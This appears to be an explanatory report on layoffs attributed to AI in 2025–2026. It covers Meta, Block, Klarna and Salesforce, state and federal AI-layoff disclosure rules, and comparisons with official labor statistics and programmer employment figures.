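Meta's motives included replacing staff with AI as well as paying for it. In January, Mark Zuckerberg and his senior executives drew up a plan called Project OT, for "Organisation Transformation", under which AI agents would do much of the daily work and small groups of people would supervise them. Reuters described the plan in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), based on internal documents and people who knew the project. Executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60% and planned waves of layoffs for May and November. Meta replied that Project OT was a scenario-planning exercise and that it had moved thousands of employees into new teams working on AI, according to Outlook Business.

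Meta's May layoffs were meant to save money for AI and to prepare for a company that would need fewer people. SiliconANGLE's *Meta could layoff 20% of its staff* (2026) relayed a March Reuters report that gave both reasons. There is much less evidence that AI was already doing the work of the people who left. IBTimes UK's *Meta To Cut 8,000 Jobs, Freeze Hiring Amid AI Push* reported that Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, expected AI tools to automate tasks that once needed large teams. Meta's internal data, however, suggested that the AI agents were not delivering the productivity gains managers had hoped for.

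The night before the May layoffs, Zuckerberg called off planning for the November round of layoffs. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, attributes this to AI agents that underdelivered. Reuters also described employees in open revolt and investors asking what Meta had to show for its spending, so the technology may not have been the only reason.

Meta's May cuts fell most heavily on engineering and product teams, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta First Asked Employees to Work From Home*, and managers also lost their jobs in disproportionate numbers. In the same week, Meta reassigned 7,000 people to groups working on AI products, nearly as many as the 8,000 it cut, as Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026) reported.

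Meta reported 75,472 employees at the end of June, down 3% from March. That total still included about 8,000 people affected by the cuts; without them, it had roughly 67,500. In July, 26 employees sued the company, alleging that it used internal AI systems and data from monitoring employees' activity to choose whose jobs to cut, in a way that disproportionately selected people on medical, parental or family leave.

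### Rehiring after the cuts

A company that has to rehire after replacing workers with AI probably overestimated what AI could do. The clearest case is Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In 2024 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. By 2025 customer satisfaction had fallen and Klarna was hiring people again. Siemiatkowski admitted that the company "went too far" and that the result was "lower quality", according to Founder Reports. Salesforce made much the same claim about the same kind of work, so Benioff's early figures may not be the final result.

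Block rehired very few of the more than 4,000 people it laid off. Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026) counted about four by mid-March, in engineering, recruiting and other departments. One of them said that managers had blamed a "clerical error" for the layoff. That is too few to count as a reversal, even if others returned later.

Meta has been reversing part of its reorganization without necessarily rehiring anyone. In September 2026 it began asking some engineers in its Applied AI division, one of the groups that had received reassigned staff, whether they wanted to be managers. Tronco (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks*, notes that some of them had been managers before the company moved them into other work. Small teams of engineers with AI tools apparently needed more coordination than Meta had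 planned.

When a company does not rehire, that is weaker evidence that AI took over the work. The company may have had more people than it needed, accepted worse service, or given the work to contractors, who don't appear in its headcount.

### The charge of AI washing

Each of the three companies had a reason to cut jobs that didn't depend on what AI could do. Block had over-hired, Salesforce may have been under pressure from activist investors, and Meta had data centers to pay for. Presenting such cuts as the result of AI would be AI washing, and in January 2026 Oxford Economics suspected some employers of doing this.

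Nearly six in ten companies admit to describing layoffs or hiring slowdowns as AI-driven when the real reason is financial, according to survey results that Founder Reports collected. This doesn't mean that the stated reason was false for six in ten job cuts attributed to AI, because the question also covered hiring slowdowns, and a company that has exaggerated once may have told the truth at other times.

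The research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at large companies that were trying out or using AI agents and other automation. About 80% reported job cuts, but their companies did not see better returns on their investment than those that had kept their staff. Helen Poitevin, who led the research, said the cuts may free up budget without creating a return.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta published a working paper in March 2026 based on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% of businesses said AI had not affected their employment or productivity over the previous three years, according to Baller Alert's *AI Job Cuts Backfire as Companies Rethink Replacing Humans*. This can be consistent with Gartner's 80%, because Gartner asked only large companies that were already using or testing AI. A company can also use AI and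 cut jobs without one having caused the other.

The Atlanta result makes it hard to believe that AI had replaced workers across the economy by early 2026, but it is less useful for judging a particular announcement. Most of the three years it covers came before December 2025, when, according to Dorsey, the models became "an order of magnitude more capable". And if even a tenth of businesses had cut jobs because of AI, those cuts could easily total 121,401.

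Some of what critics call AI washing is probably honest error. Meta's executives made detailed private plans to hand work over to agents, which they would hardly have done if AI had been only an excuse for investors. They believed in the technology, but it did less than they expected. The difference affects how to read the count of job cuts attributed to AI, because a mistaken forecast is still the real reason for a cut, even if AI never does the work, while a false explanation hides the reason.

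### Why some companies don't mention AI

Critics of AI washing often point to the stock market. Block's shares were up 17% on the morning after its announcement, and had been up more than 20% before the market opened, according to Kurtenbach (2026). Investors clearly liked the news, but not necessarily because of the AI explanation. Shareholders would have welcomed the expected saving of $800 million to $900 million a year, about 40% of Block's adjusted operating income in 2025, whatever reason the company gave.

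Naming AI as a reason for job cuts also puts off employees and possible recruits, as Andy Challenger has pointed out. By May, for example, many Meta employees were convinced that the company's AI projects were partly meant to replace them. After the layoffs, Meta had low morale and a "mercenary" culture, according to Klaric (2026) in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. This is a serious problem for Meta because it needs those engineers to build its AI.

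Executives therefore have reasons to say different things to different people. Benioff told a United Nations summit on AI that the technology wouldn't wipe out white-collar jobs, then told a podcast audience a few weeks later that he needed fewer employees (Morgan, 2025, *AI Agents Drive 4,000 Job Cuts in Salesforce Support Division*). When the software company GitLab cut about 350 jobs in June 2026, it mentioned only realigning its operating structure in its filing with the US securities regulator, but its chief executive, Bill Staples, talked about AI in public. Anyone who read only the filing would have attributed the cuts to restructuring.

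The incentive to please investors matters most to publicly traded companies. A private company or a hospital has no share price to lift, but it still has staff who may be angry, and it may have a union, as Montefiore does. Such employers probably attribute too few of their cuts to AI, while some large technology companies attribute too many.

On 4 November 2026, the day after it reported a strong third quarter, Block told more employees that it was eliminating their jobs. Dorsey had argued in February for one large cut, saying that repeated rounds destroy morale and trust. The employees worked in customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content operations, and the company has not said how many there were. The message to staff, which Business Insider saw and Baller Alert quotes, mentioned "using better tools to handle routine tasks" but not AI.

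If those tools are AI, the November cuts are a better example of software taking over people's work than those in February, when Dorsey was estimating how small a company he could run. But only the February cuts came with an explanation that clearly belonged under "Artificial Intelligence".

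## New York's layoff form and other attempts at an official count

Companies choose how to explain their layoffs in public, but a government can put the same question to all of them. New York State has done so since March 2025, on the notice that employers must file before a large layoff. In nearly a year, 162 employers filed more than 750 notices, covering almost 28,300 workers, and none of them gave AI as a reason, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*

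Connecticut and California passed their own disclosure rules in 2026. Two bills that would go further, one in New York and one in Congress, do not appear to have become law by early December.

### The federal notice law

The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with 100 or more employees to give 60 days' notice of layoffs that affect at least 50 workers at a single location, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs*. Unless the site is closing, a layoff of fewer than 500 people requires notice only if it affects at least a third of the staff there. A company with 2,000 people at its headquarters can therefore lay off 400 of them without giving notice.

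Employers send the notice to the workers or their union, to the state and to local government. They have to give the expected date, but they don't have to explain the layoff unless they want to be excused from the full 60 days' notice. The law doesn't require them to mention AI. In *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026), a July analysis for legislators, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says policymakers lack reliable data on when, where and how AI contributes to layoffs.

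### The question on New York's form

New York's own notice law generally requires companies with 50 or more employees to give 90 days' notice of layoffs. It applies to layoffs of at least 25 people if they make up a third of the staff at a site, and to any layoff of 250 or more.

Governor Kathy Hochul announced in January 2025 that the state would use these layoff notices to learn about AI's role in job cuts. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) pointed out that week that employers' reluctance to admit AI's role was an obstacle. The new question about AI took effect in March, according to Bloomberg Tax's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025).

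Employers tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and those who tick it must name the technology, according to the National Law Review. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) lists AI and robotic processes among the choices.

The tally of 162 employers dates from early 2026. In December, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) again reported that no notice had cited AI, but this covered only the first year, and the state doesn't seem to have published a later figure. The known results therefore stop just before the spring of 2026, when employers nationwide attributed 75,410 job cuts to AI in three months.

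Employers attributed 4.5% of the job cuts in the Challenger count for 2025 to AI. At that rate, about 1,300 of the 28,300 workers covered by New York's notices would have had their layoffs attributed to AI. But more than half of the AI-attributed cuts in the Challenger count came in October, probably from a small number of companies. Many of those companies may have had few staff in New York, which makes the state's count of zero less surprising.

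### Why no employer named AI

AI may simply have caused very few layoffs in New York that year. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveyed businesses in New York and northern New Jersey in August 2025. Its research blog, Liberty Street Economics, reported that AI use had risen notably but that very few firms had laid anyone off because of it, and that firms were more likely to retrain workers.

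The central bank's survey is better evidence than the form because firms have little to lose by answering it honestly. But it can miss large cuts at a few big employers, and some of the firms surveyed said they had scaled back hiring because of AI, which the layoff form doesn't cover.

The form's question is broad. "Technological innovation or automation" includes much more than AI, and the technology only has to have contributed to the job losses. But the form covers only some job losses. The nurses' union blamed AI when Montefiore eliminated the jobs of 12 nurses in the Bronx, for example, but the cut was too small to require a notice.

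Employers may also disagree about what "contributed" means. A company that cuts its payroll to help pay for data centers, as Meta did, could honestly leave the box unchecked because technology hasn't taken over the jobs. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox." Gutstein and Uddin, also lawyers, describe the box as mandatory, so even lawyers seem unsure how binding it is.

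Ticking the box can also hurt an employer's reputation. Sarah Rodehorst, the chief executive of Onwards HR, which works with employers on layoffs, described a "real reputational risk" in blaming AI, according to the company's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). Leaving the box empty carries almost no risk. Hochul had the labor department change the form without amending the notice law, and there seems to be no specific penalty for a wrong answer. The state would also struggle to prove an answer wrong when a layoff had several causes.

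Naming AI in a public announcement can please investors. Ticking a box on a state form does not raise a company's share price, so the company takes the reputational risk and gets nothing in return. GitLab did not mention AI in its securities filing, which fits this pattern.

Most of the 162 employers probably had no AI-related cuts to report. But even if several did, the form would likely have produced a number close to zero, because employers had good reason to leave the box empty. The result is therefore weak evidence about how many layoffs AI caused. A New York State Senate bill from January 2026, *S8928* (2026), would amend the state's labor law to require disclosure of AI's role in workforce reductions.

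### What the newer measures would count

The other measures differ in who must report and in how large a part AI must have played.

| Measure | Who reports | What they report | Required link to AI | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York form, since March 2025 | Employers with 50 or more staff, before a large layoff | A ticked or empty box, and the technology | Technology "contributed" | Apparently none for a wrong answer |
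| Connecticut SB 5, since October 2026 | Employers that file a federal layoff notice | Yes or no | Layoffs "related to" AI or another technological change | Apparently none for this duty |
| California SB 951, signed in September 2026 | Sites with 75 or more staff, before laying off 50 or more, moving or closing | Number of jobs, occupations, tasks and type of AI | "In whole or in substantial part" | Up to $500 a day for failing to give notice |
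| New York S8706-B, passed in June 2026, apparently unsigned | Businesses with more than 50 staff, and all publicly traded ones | Yearly estimates of workers displaced, workers hired and jobs left unfilled | "In full or in part" | Up to $500 a day for failing to report |
| Federal S. 3108, in committee | Publicly traded companies and federal agencies, with some private companies later | Quarterly numbers of layoffs, hires, unfilled jobs and people retrained | "Substantially due to" AI | None in the sponsors' outline |

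These standards would produce different totals from the same layoffs. Visa attributed its 2,600 job cuts at least partly to AI, so a company in its position would probably have to report them under an "in part" standard. It is debatable whether they were "substantially" due to AI.

### Connecticut

Governor Ned Lamont signed Connecticut's law on 27 May 2026, according to Mondaq. Since 1 October, whenever employers file a federal layoff notice, they have had to tell the state labor department whether the job losses are connected with their use of AI "or another technological change", according to Proskauer's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law*. On the National Law Review's reading, this includes cases where technology was only a contributing factor.

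Connecticut's requirement is a small improvement on New York's checkbox. An employer that denies AI was involved has to say so explicitly, which is harder to explain away later than an empty box. But a yes may be less informative than in New York, because the statute groups AI with every other technological change. A warehouse that installs new conveyor belts and a bank that replaces its call center with a chatbot could both answer yes.

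### California

California's SB 951, signed on 30 September 2026, requires much more detail. It applies when AI or other automated technology "replacing or automating employment positions" causes a mass layoff in whole or in substantial part. The employer's notice must give the number, occupation and location of the jobs lost to the technology, the tasks it will take over, and the type of system, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026). The top of the notice must include the words "This notice is for a technology displacement". The state's Employment Development Department will publish summaries of these notices and a statewide summary every quarter.

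The occupations are the most useful detail for learning about programmers, because the Challenger count doesn't include occupations. If employers comply, California will be able to publish how many programmers they say they laid off because of AI, at least in layoffs large enough to need a notice.

Salesforce, Block and Meta all have their headquarters in California, and their past cuts show how the definition might apply. Salesforce's cuts to support jobs would fit it well if Benioff's account is right. Meta could argue that saving money for data centers is not the same as replacing workers with AI. Block could probably defend either answer, because its cuts were based on a forecast of what AI would make possible.

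Legislators narrowed the bill considerably before passing it. It began as a separate law requiring 90 days' notice for layoffs of 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less, according to the versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026). Workers who lost their jobs to technology would have had the first chance at other positions with the employer. Companies would also have had to notify the state when they stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI.

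The final act replaces that last duty with a state report on AI and hiring, due by 1 January 2028. The department may choose which of several topics to cover, and it may simply summarize existing research. So for at least the next year, California will count some of the people employers dismiss because of AI, but not those they decide not to hire because of it.

The new rules don't change the size of layoff that requires notice, the 60-day notice period or the penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. An employer that fails to give notice still faces a civil penalty of up to $500 a day. It is less clear what happens to an employer that files on time but leaves out AI.

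The start date is uncertain too. Giella gives July 2027, but the act doesn't include that date, and most California laws take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them.

### New York's bill for yearly reports

The AI Labor Information Act, New York State Senate bill *S8706-B* (2026), would require annual reports on how AI affects employment, whether or not a company has had a large layoff. It would apply to every business that operates in New York and either has more than 50 employees or is publicly traded. By 1 March each year, these businesses would estimate how many employees AI had displaced or left with shorter hours in the previous year, how many they had hired or given longer hours because of AI, and how many vacated positions they had decided not to fill because of it.

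These questions cover much of what the Challenger count misses, including small layoffs and jobs that disappear when someone leaves. They also cover jobs AI creates, so the results could give some idea of AI's net effect on jobs. The bill doesn't limit the estimates to employees in New York, so a national company could report all its staff or only those in the state. The labor department would have to settle this when it designs the forms.

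The bill would penalize businesses for failing to report, but it has no separate penalty for a poor estimate. Businesses would have 90 days to comply after notice of a violation. A company that refused for a whole year would owe at most $182,500, which is little for a large employer.

The Senate passed the bill on 4 June 2026, after the Assembly approved it earlier that week (Bloomberg Law, *New York Moves Toward Mandate on Disclosing AI Impact in Hiring*, 2026). Three months later, lawmakers were still urging Governor Hochul to act (*New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation*, 2026). There is no sign that she had signed or vetoed it by early December, but many bills reach the governor near the end of the year, so the delay isn't unusual. Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill* suggests she might sign it in exchange for delaying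 the first reports, due on 1 March 2027.

### The proposal in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* on 5 November 2025. It would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor within 30 days of the end of each quarter. Each report would give the numbers of layoffs, hires, unfilled positions and retrained workers, with industry codes, according to CongressDocket's *A bill to require reports regarding artificial intelligence-related job impacts*. The department could add the questions to existing federal surveys.

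The bill would count layoffs and hires "substantially due to" AI, according to PolicySoup's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*. Workplace Privacy Report's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) explains that the bill also provides for rules to cover some private companies, based on factors such as revenue and number of employees. Until those rules are in place, a large private employer could replace thousands of people without reporting anything.

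Sen. Warner's office (2025) says the bill would require the quarterly reports and require the department to publish the results, but it lists no penalty. Without one, companies might treat the reports much as they have treated New York's box, although a quarterly request for figures is harder to overlook.

The Senate bill was still in committee in December 2026. Democrats Steven Horsford and Sara Jacobs and Republican James Moylan introduced a House version in June. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless Congress passes one first.

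### Whether the rules make employers more guarded

The Business Council of New York State, which has more than 3,200 members, opposes the state's reporting bill. It argues in *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)* that companies can't separate the effects of AI from ordinary restructuring or market changes, and that the state would punish them for failing to report what nobody can measure. It also expects the paperwork to discourage companies from adopting AI, and fears that the published results could expose trade secrets.

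Andy Challenger expects regulation to make companies more careful about naming AI, which is the bigger danger for anyone trying to count job losses. If a company credits AI when speaking to investors but denies its role to the state, a union or a former employee's lawyer can compare the two statements. The easiest way to avoid this is to leave AI out of both. The Challenger count would then fall, and the official count would not improve.

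In the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), the bill's sponsors, Michelle Hinchey and Harry Bronson, answer that the state needs regular data by industry and region to plan training and decide where to invest. A better answer to the worry about guarded employers is that the state's annual report would combine figures by sector, location and size of business, so an employer could admit to replacing 200 people without appearing in a public list. California's notices offer less protection because they also go to the affected employees and local officials.

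Even with combined figures, the Business Council is right that many companies couldn't say how many of their cuts were due to AI, and Visa might well be one of them. But the bill calls only for estimates, which some companies already produce. Benioff, for example, told a podcast audience that he needs 4,000 fewer support staff, and Salesforce could give a labor department a similar figure.

So far there is little sign that disclosure rules have stopped employers from naming AI as a reason for job cuts. Employers named it far more often in 2026 than in 2025, although New York had been asking about it since March 2025. AI-attributed cuts reached their lowest monthly total of 2026 in October, just after California's governor signed SB 951 on September 30, but the decline had begun well before the signing and the number rebounded in November. This is only weak evidence against the objection,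 because the rules in force by then gave companies little to fear.

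## How the count compares with official layoff statistics

Employers attributed 121,401 job cuts to AI from January to October 2026, an average of about 12,140 a month. In October alone, US employers laid off or discharged roughly 1.6 million people for all reasons, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026). The monthly average for AI-attributed cuts equals about 0.8% of that total.

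These figures can be compared only for scale. Announced cuts are not completed layoffs, so the 12,140 are not strictly part of the 1.6 million.

### What the federal figures record

The 1.6 million comes from the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS). Every month the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) asks about 21,000 workplaces how many jobs they have open, how many people they hired and how many left. Employers classify departures as quits, as layoffs and discharges, or as other separations such as retirements. Layoffs and discharges include dismissals for poor work and the end of seasonal jobs, as well as job cuts. The BLS doesn't ask why employers let people go, so it can't report how many lost their jobs to AI.

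The Department of Labor also publishes a weekly count of new unemployment claims, using figures from the states. Claimants have to explain how they lost their job, because people who quit usually don't qualify, but the states only need to know whether the employer ran out of work for them. A support agent whose employer installed a chatbot and a builder whose project lost its funding would both report a lack of work.

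People were filing about 860,000 unemployment claims a month in mid-October, little more than half the number of layoffs and discharges. Some people who lose a job don't qualify for benefits, and others find new work quickly or never apply.

The BLS used to collect employers' reasons for large layoffs. Its Mass Layoff Statistics program identified employers whose former staff had filed at least 50 new benefit claims within five weeks. If a layoff lasted more than 30 days, officials asked the employer for the main economic reason. The possible answers included automation and technological advances, alongside slack demand, restructuring and cost control. The BLS ended the program in 2013 because of budget cuts.

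That program would have shared some of the Challenger count's weaknesses, since it also relied on employers and recorded one main reason per layoff. But it identified layoffs from claims for unemployment benefits rather than from announcements. And because the BLS published only totals, an employer had little to gain or lose by naming technology as the reason.

### How large the AI-attributed cuts are

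| Monthly figure | Number | 12,140 AI-attributed cuts as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| All announced job cuts, average for January to October 2026 | 61,719 | 20% |
| New benefit claims, at the mid-October 2026 rate | about 860,000 | 1.4% |
| Layoffs and discharges, October 2026 | about 1.6 million | 0.8% |
| Hires, October 2026 | 5,365,000 | 0.2% |

AI's 20% share is of announced cuts, not of all layoffs. The cuts in the Challenger count, for all reasons combined, equal only about 4% of layoffs and discharges. Even the 38,579 cuts that employers attributed to AI in May equal only about 2.4% of a typical month's layoffs.

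The Challenger count misses some losses and exaggerates others, so the share of layoffs caused by AI could be higher or lower than 0.8%, and layoff statistics can't show which. Even if AI had caused ten times as many layoffs as employers attributed to it, that would still be less than 8% of the total, and the monthly total often changes by about that much. The statistics are more useful for testing claims that AI has caused far more layoffs than that. The BLS also counted 1.6 million layoffs and discharges in September, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September* (2026). If AI had been causing half a million layoffs every month, layoffs for other reasons would have had to fall to an implausibly low level.

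### Few layoffs and weak hiring in autumn 2026

New claims for unemployment benefits fell to 194,000 in the week ending 17 October, according to International Business Times' *U.S. Layoffs Are Near A 57-Year Low* (2026). They had reached 189,000 in July, the lowest since 1969. 李 reported that by late September they had been below 200,000 for three weeks in a row. The US labor force is now about twice as large as in 1969, so a worker's risk of being laid off is lower than the comparison with that year suggests.

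Finding work had become harder. In September, about 1.94 million people had been unemployed for at least 27 weeks, more than a quarter of all the unemployed. Employers announced the fewest planned hires for any September since 2011.

Payrolls then fell by 6,000 in November, which the BLS described as "essentially unchanged", according to Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026). Economists had forecast a gain of 86,000. The BLS also lowered its earlier figures for September and October by a total of 78,000 jobs, according to Inquisitr's *US economy loses 6,000 jobs in November as unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). The unemployment rate fell from 4.1% to 4.0%, but the labor force shrank by 178,000. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, said unemployment fell "for not great reasons", because fewer people were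 looking for work.

November looks weaker than the year as a whole. Employers had added an average of 67,000 jobs a month over the previous year, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026). In 2025 they added 9,700 a month, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026). Job growth therefore improved in the same year that AI-attributed cuts more than doubled, so whatever effect AI had on jobs, other factors had a larger effect on the total.

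Layoffs can be low while job prospects are poor, because firing and hiring are separate decisions. Wiseman (2026), in *The number of Americans applying for jobless aid slips to 203,000*, describes a "no hire, no fire" job market. Companies remember how hard it was to find workers after the COVID-19 lockdowns and are reluctant to let people go, but they aren't hiring many either. People with jobs are fairly safe, while new graduates and the unemployed compete for few openings. Unemployment stays low partly because fewer people are competing for jobs. More than 1.3 million left the labor force over the year to August, while baby boomers were retiring and the government was restricting immigration.

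Employers had several reasons to hire cautiously that had nothing to do with AI. Andy Challenger listed energy costs, the war with Iran, rising interest rates and the possibility of much higher health care costs. Weak hiring in 2026 is therefore not by itself evidence that AI was taking jobs.

### Why layoff data would miss an effect on hiring

AI could reduce employment considerably without causing any layoffs. Employers hired 5.365 million people in October. If they had hired just 0.23% fewer because of AI, the number of people not hired would have matched the average month's AI-attributed cuts. A 2% reduction would have meant about 107,000 fewer hires, more than the economy's average monthly job gain. (The loss of jobs would be somewhat smaller than that, because people who can't find a new job tend to keep the old one.)

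None of this would show up as a layoff. Someone who has never had a job usually can't claim unemployment benefits either, because eligibility depends on recent earnings. A graduate without a job counts toward the unemployment rate while looking for work, but not after they stop looking.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, provides some evidence of such an effect among new graduates. In the college majors most exposed to AI, their employment initially fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13%. Exposure means the extent to which AI can do, or is already doing, an occupation's tasks. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors. Layoff statistics would not include these graduates, though they may have lost a good deal of income.

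Job openings rose to 7.739 million in October, the most since May 2024, which seems to suggest the opposite. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, points out that much of the increase came in white-collar fields that seem vulnerable to AI. Openings in finance and insurance rose by 162,000, to 443,000. That is a 58% rise in one month, and the data are preliminary, so some of it is probably noise. An opening is also only an intention to hire, and actual hires across the economy fell by 104,000.

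### Whether AI has changed employment overall

If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the occupations it can do best should be losing workers relative to the rest. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, looks for this in the monthly household survey that also produces the unemployment rate. It compares each occupation's share of all workers with its share in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. In *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, published by Brookings, the lab's researchers reported a broadly stable labor market over the first 33 months.

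In a 14 October 2026 update, the lab again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, and no clear sign that changes in the occupational mix had followed AI's arrival, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Elena Magrini of Lightcast likewise told Human Resources Director that she saw no mass replacement.

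Since 2022, the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers whose occupations are most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth, according to SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research. If AI had been the main cause of rising unemployment, the rate should have risen more among the most exposed workers.

An effect as small as the Challenger count implies would not show up in these comparisons. About 166 million people in the US had a job in November, and the 121,401 job cuts in the count equal 0.07% of that number. Even if every cut had put someone out of work and none of those people had found another job, the unemployment rate would be less than 0.1 percentage points higher. The comparison of unemployment rates also leaves out people looking for their first job, because the survey classifies unemployed people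 by the last job they held.

In January, Oxford Economics cited slow growth in output per worker as evidence against mass replacement, but that evidence has since become weaker. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% from July to September, while the number of jobs was growing by about half a percent a year, so output per worker must have risen quickly. But this is one quarter, and some of the growth came from spending on AI, such as data center construction. Productivity can also rise because people get more done with AI tools, without anyone losing a job.

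Payroll figures by industry are less reassuring than the totals. Employment in the information industry, which includes software publishers and web search companies, fell by 119,000 in the year to October, to 2.73 million, according to Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026). The similarity to the figure of 121,401 is a coincidence, because the industry also includes film studios, broadcasters and telephone companies, and its loss is a net change over a different period. Professional and business services, which also employ many technology workers, gained 269,000 jobs over the same year. Wolf Street notes that many people who left the information industry now do similar work elsewhere.

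### What employers report in surveys

In the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's 2026 regional business survey, more than 60% of service firms and about half of manufacturers were using AI, up from 40% and 26% a year earlier, according to the bank's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026). TechRadar's *The AI layoffs may have finally ended* reports that only 4% of the service firms using AI had laid anyone off because of it in the previous six months, and no manufacturers had. About 13% of service firms said AI had led them to hire more people.

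Firms laid off few workers partly because they were using AI lightly. Their investments in it were generally modest, and in most firms only a small share of staff used it, according to Liberty Street Economics. Retraining was still the most common response to AI.

The survey counts firms rather than jobs, so the 4% could represent a few job cuts or several thousand, depending on which firms they were. Employers had reported no AI-related cuts on New York's layoff form by early 2026. This doesn't contradict the survey, which covers later months and includes layoffs too small to require a notice.

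Employers have tended to predict more AI layoffs than they make. In the 2025 survey, 13% of service firms expected to lay people off because of AI within six months, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Leads to Retraining, not Replacing, Workers* (2025). About the same share had expected this in 2024, but very few did it, according to HR Dive. Nearly a quarter of the service firms planning to use AI in 2025 expected to hire fewer workers. Based on those plans, AI seemed more likely to reduce hiring than to cause layoffs.

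National figures on AI use are lower than those from New York. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used a Census Bureau survey of businesses from November 2025 to January 2026 and found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. Large companies used AI more than small ones, so these firms employed 32% of workers. The New York survey took place later and covered a single region, which may explain part of the difference.

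The Census result means that about two thirds of workers were at firms that had not adopted AI when 2026 began, so few of them could have lost their jobs to their own employer's AI by then. The large companies that were using AI are also the kind whose layoffs make the news, so layoff announcements may make AI seem more widespread than it was.

### Unemployment claims in California

California has gone further than the federal government in linking benefit claims to AI. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) sorts the state's new claims by how exposed each claimant's occupation is to AI. It measures exposure in two ways, by what AI could do in the occupation and by what people already use it for. This method does not rely on employers' explanations, but a claim from an exposed occupation may have nothing to do with AI.

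Up to May 2026, the researchers found no statewide surge in unemployment claims from AI-exposed occupations, and those occupations' share of claims was not significantly higher than before the pandemic. But claims rose among college-educated workers in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release and stayed high. Claims from exposed occupations also rose sharply in the San Francisco Bay Area and were particularly high in technology sectors across the state.

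By September, the three-month average of claims from highly exposed occupations was falling, by 4.4% on the first measure and 9.1% on the second. This fits the Challenger count, in which AI-attributed cuts were low in August and September.

The rise in claims among technology workers is the strongest sign in layoff data that AI may have led to job losses. But the rise began soon after November 2022, when AI tools could do far less than they can now and technology companies were starting to lay off people they had hired during the pandemic. AI therefore probably explains little of the early increase. It could explain more of the claims in 2025 and 2026, but Hyman and colleagues can't separate its effects from those of over-hiring, because both affected many of the same workers.

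## Programmers and software developers in federal statistics

No official US source shows how many programmers have lost their jobs to AI. Federal surveys estimate how many people work as programmers and how many people lose jobs, but none includes a question about whether AI was the reason. Estimates of the occupation's size also differ widely, from about 92,000 people in a survey of employers for 2025 to almost 300,000 in household data for 2024.

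### Two occupations that people call programming

Federal statistics use the word "programmer" for a much smaller group than in everyday speech, where it means anyone who writes software. Computer programmers write and test code from specifications that software developers or others have drawn up, according to O*NET OnLine's *Computer Programmers*, an entry in an occupational database sponsored by the Department of Labor. Software developers find out what users need and design software to meet those needs, and some also write the code, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, which is also the source for the median pay in the table below.

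The employee counts come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). The last three rows come from the bureau's projections, which include self-employed people.

| | Computer programmers | Software developers |
|---|---|---|
| Employees, May 2025 | 92,230 | 1,687,890 |
| Median annual pay, May 2025 | $100,390 | $135,980 |
| All jobs, 2025 | 110,800 | 1,717,800 |
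| Projected jobs, 2035 | 102,700 | 1,892,600 |
| Projected change, 2025 to 2035 | down 7.3% | up 10.2% |

Employers have about 18 software developers for every computer programmer. The boundary between the two occupations is blurred, though, and O*NET OnLine lists "Java Developer" as a job title for programmers. If someone does the work of two occupations, the employer should report the one that requires more skill, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics May 2025 Survey Methods*. So a programmer who starts using an AI tool for routine coding and takes on more design work may be reclassified as a software developer, which would reduce the number of programmers in the statistics even though nobody had lost a job.

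### A headline about the smaller group

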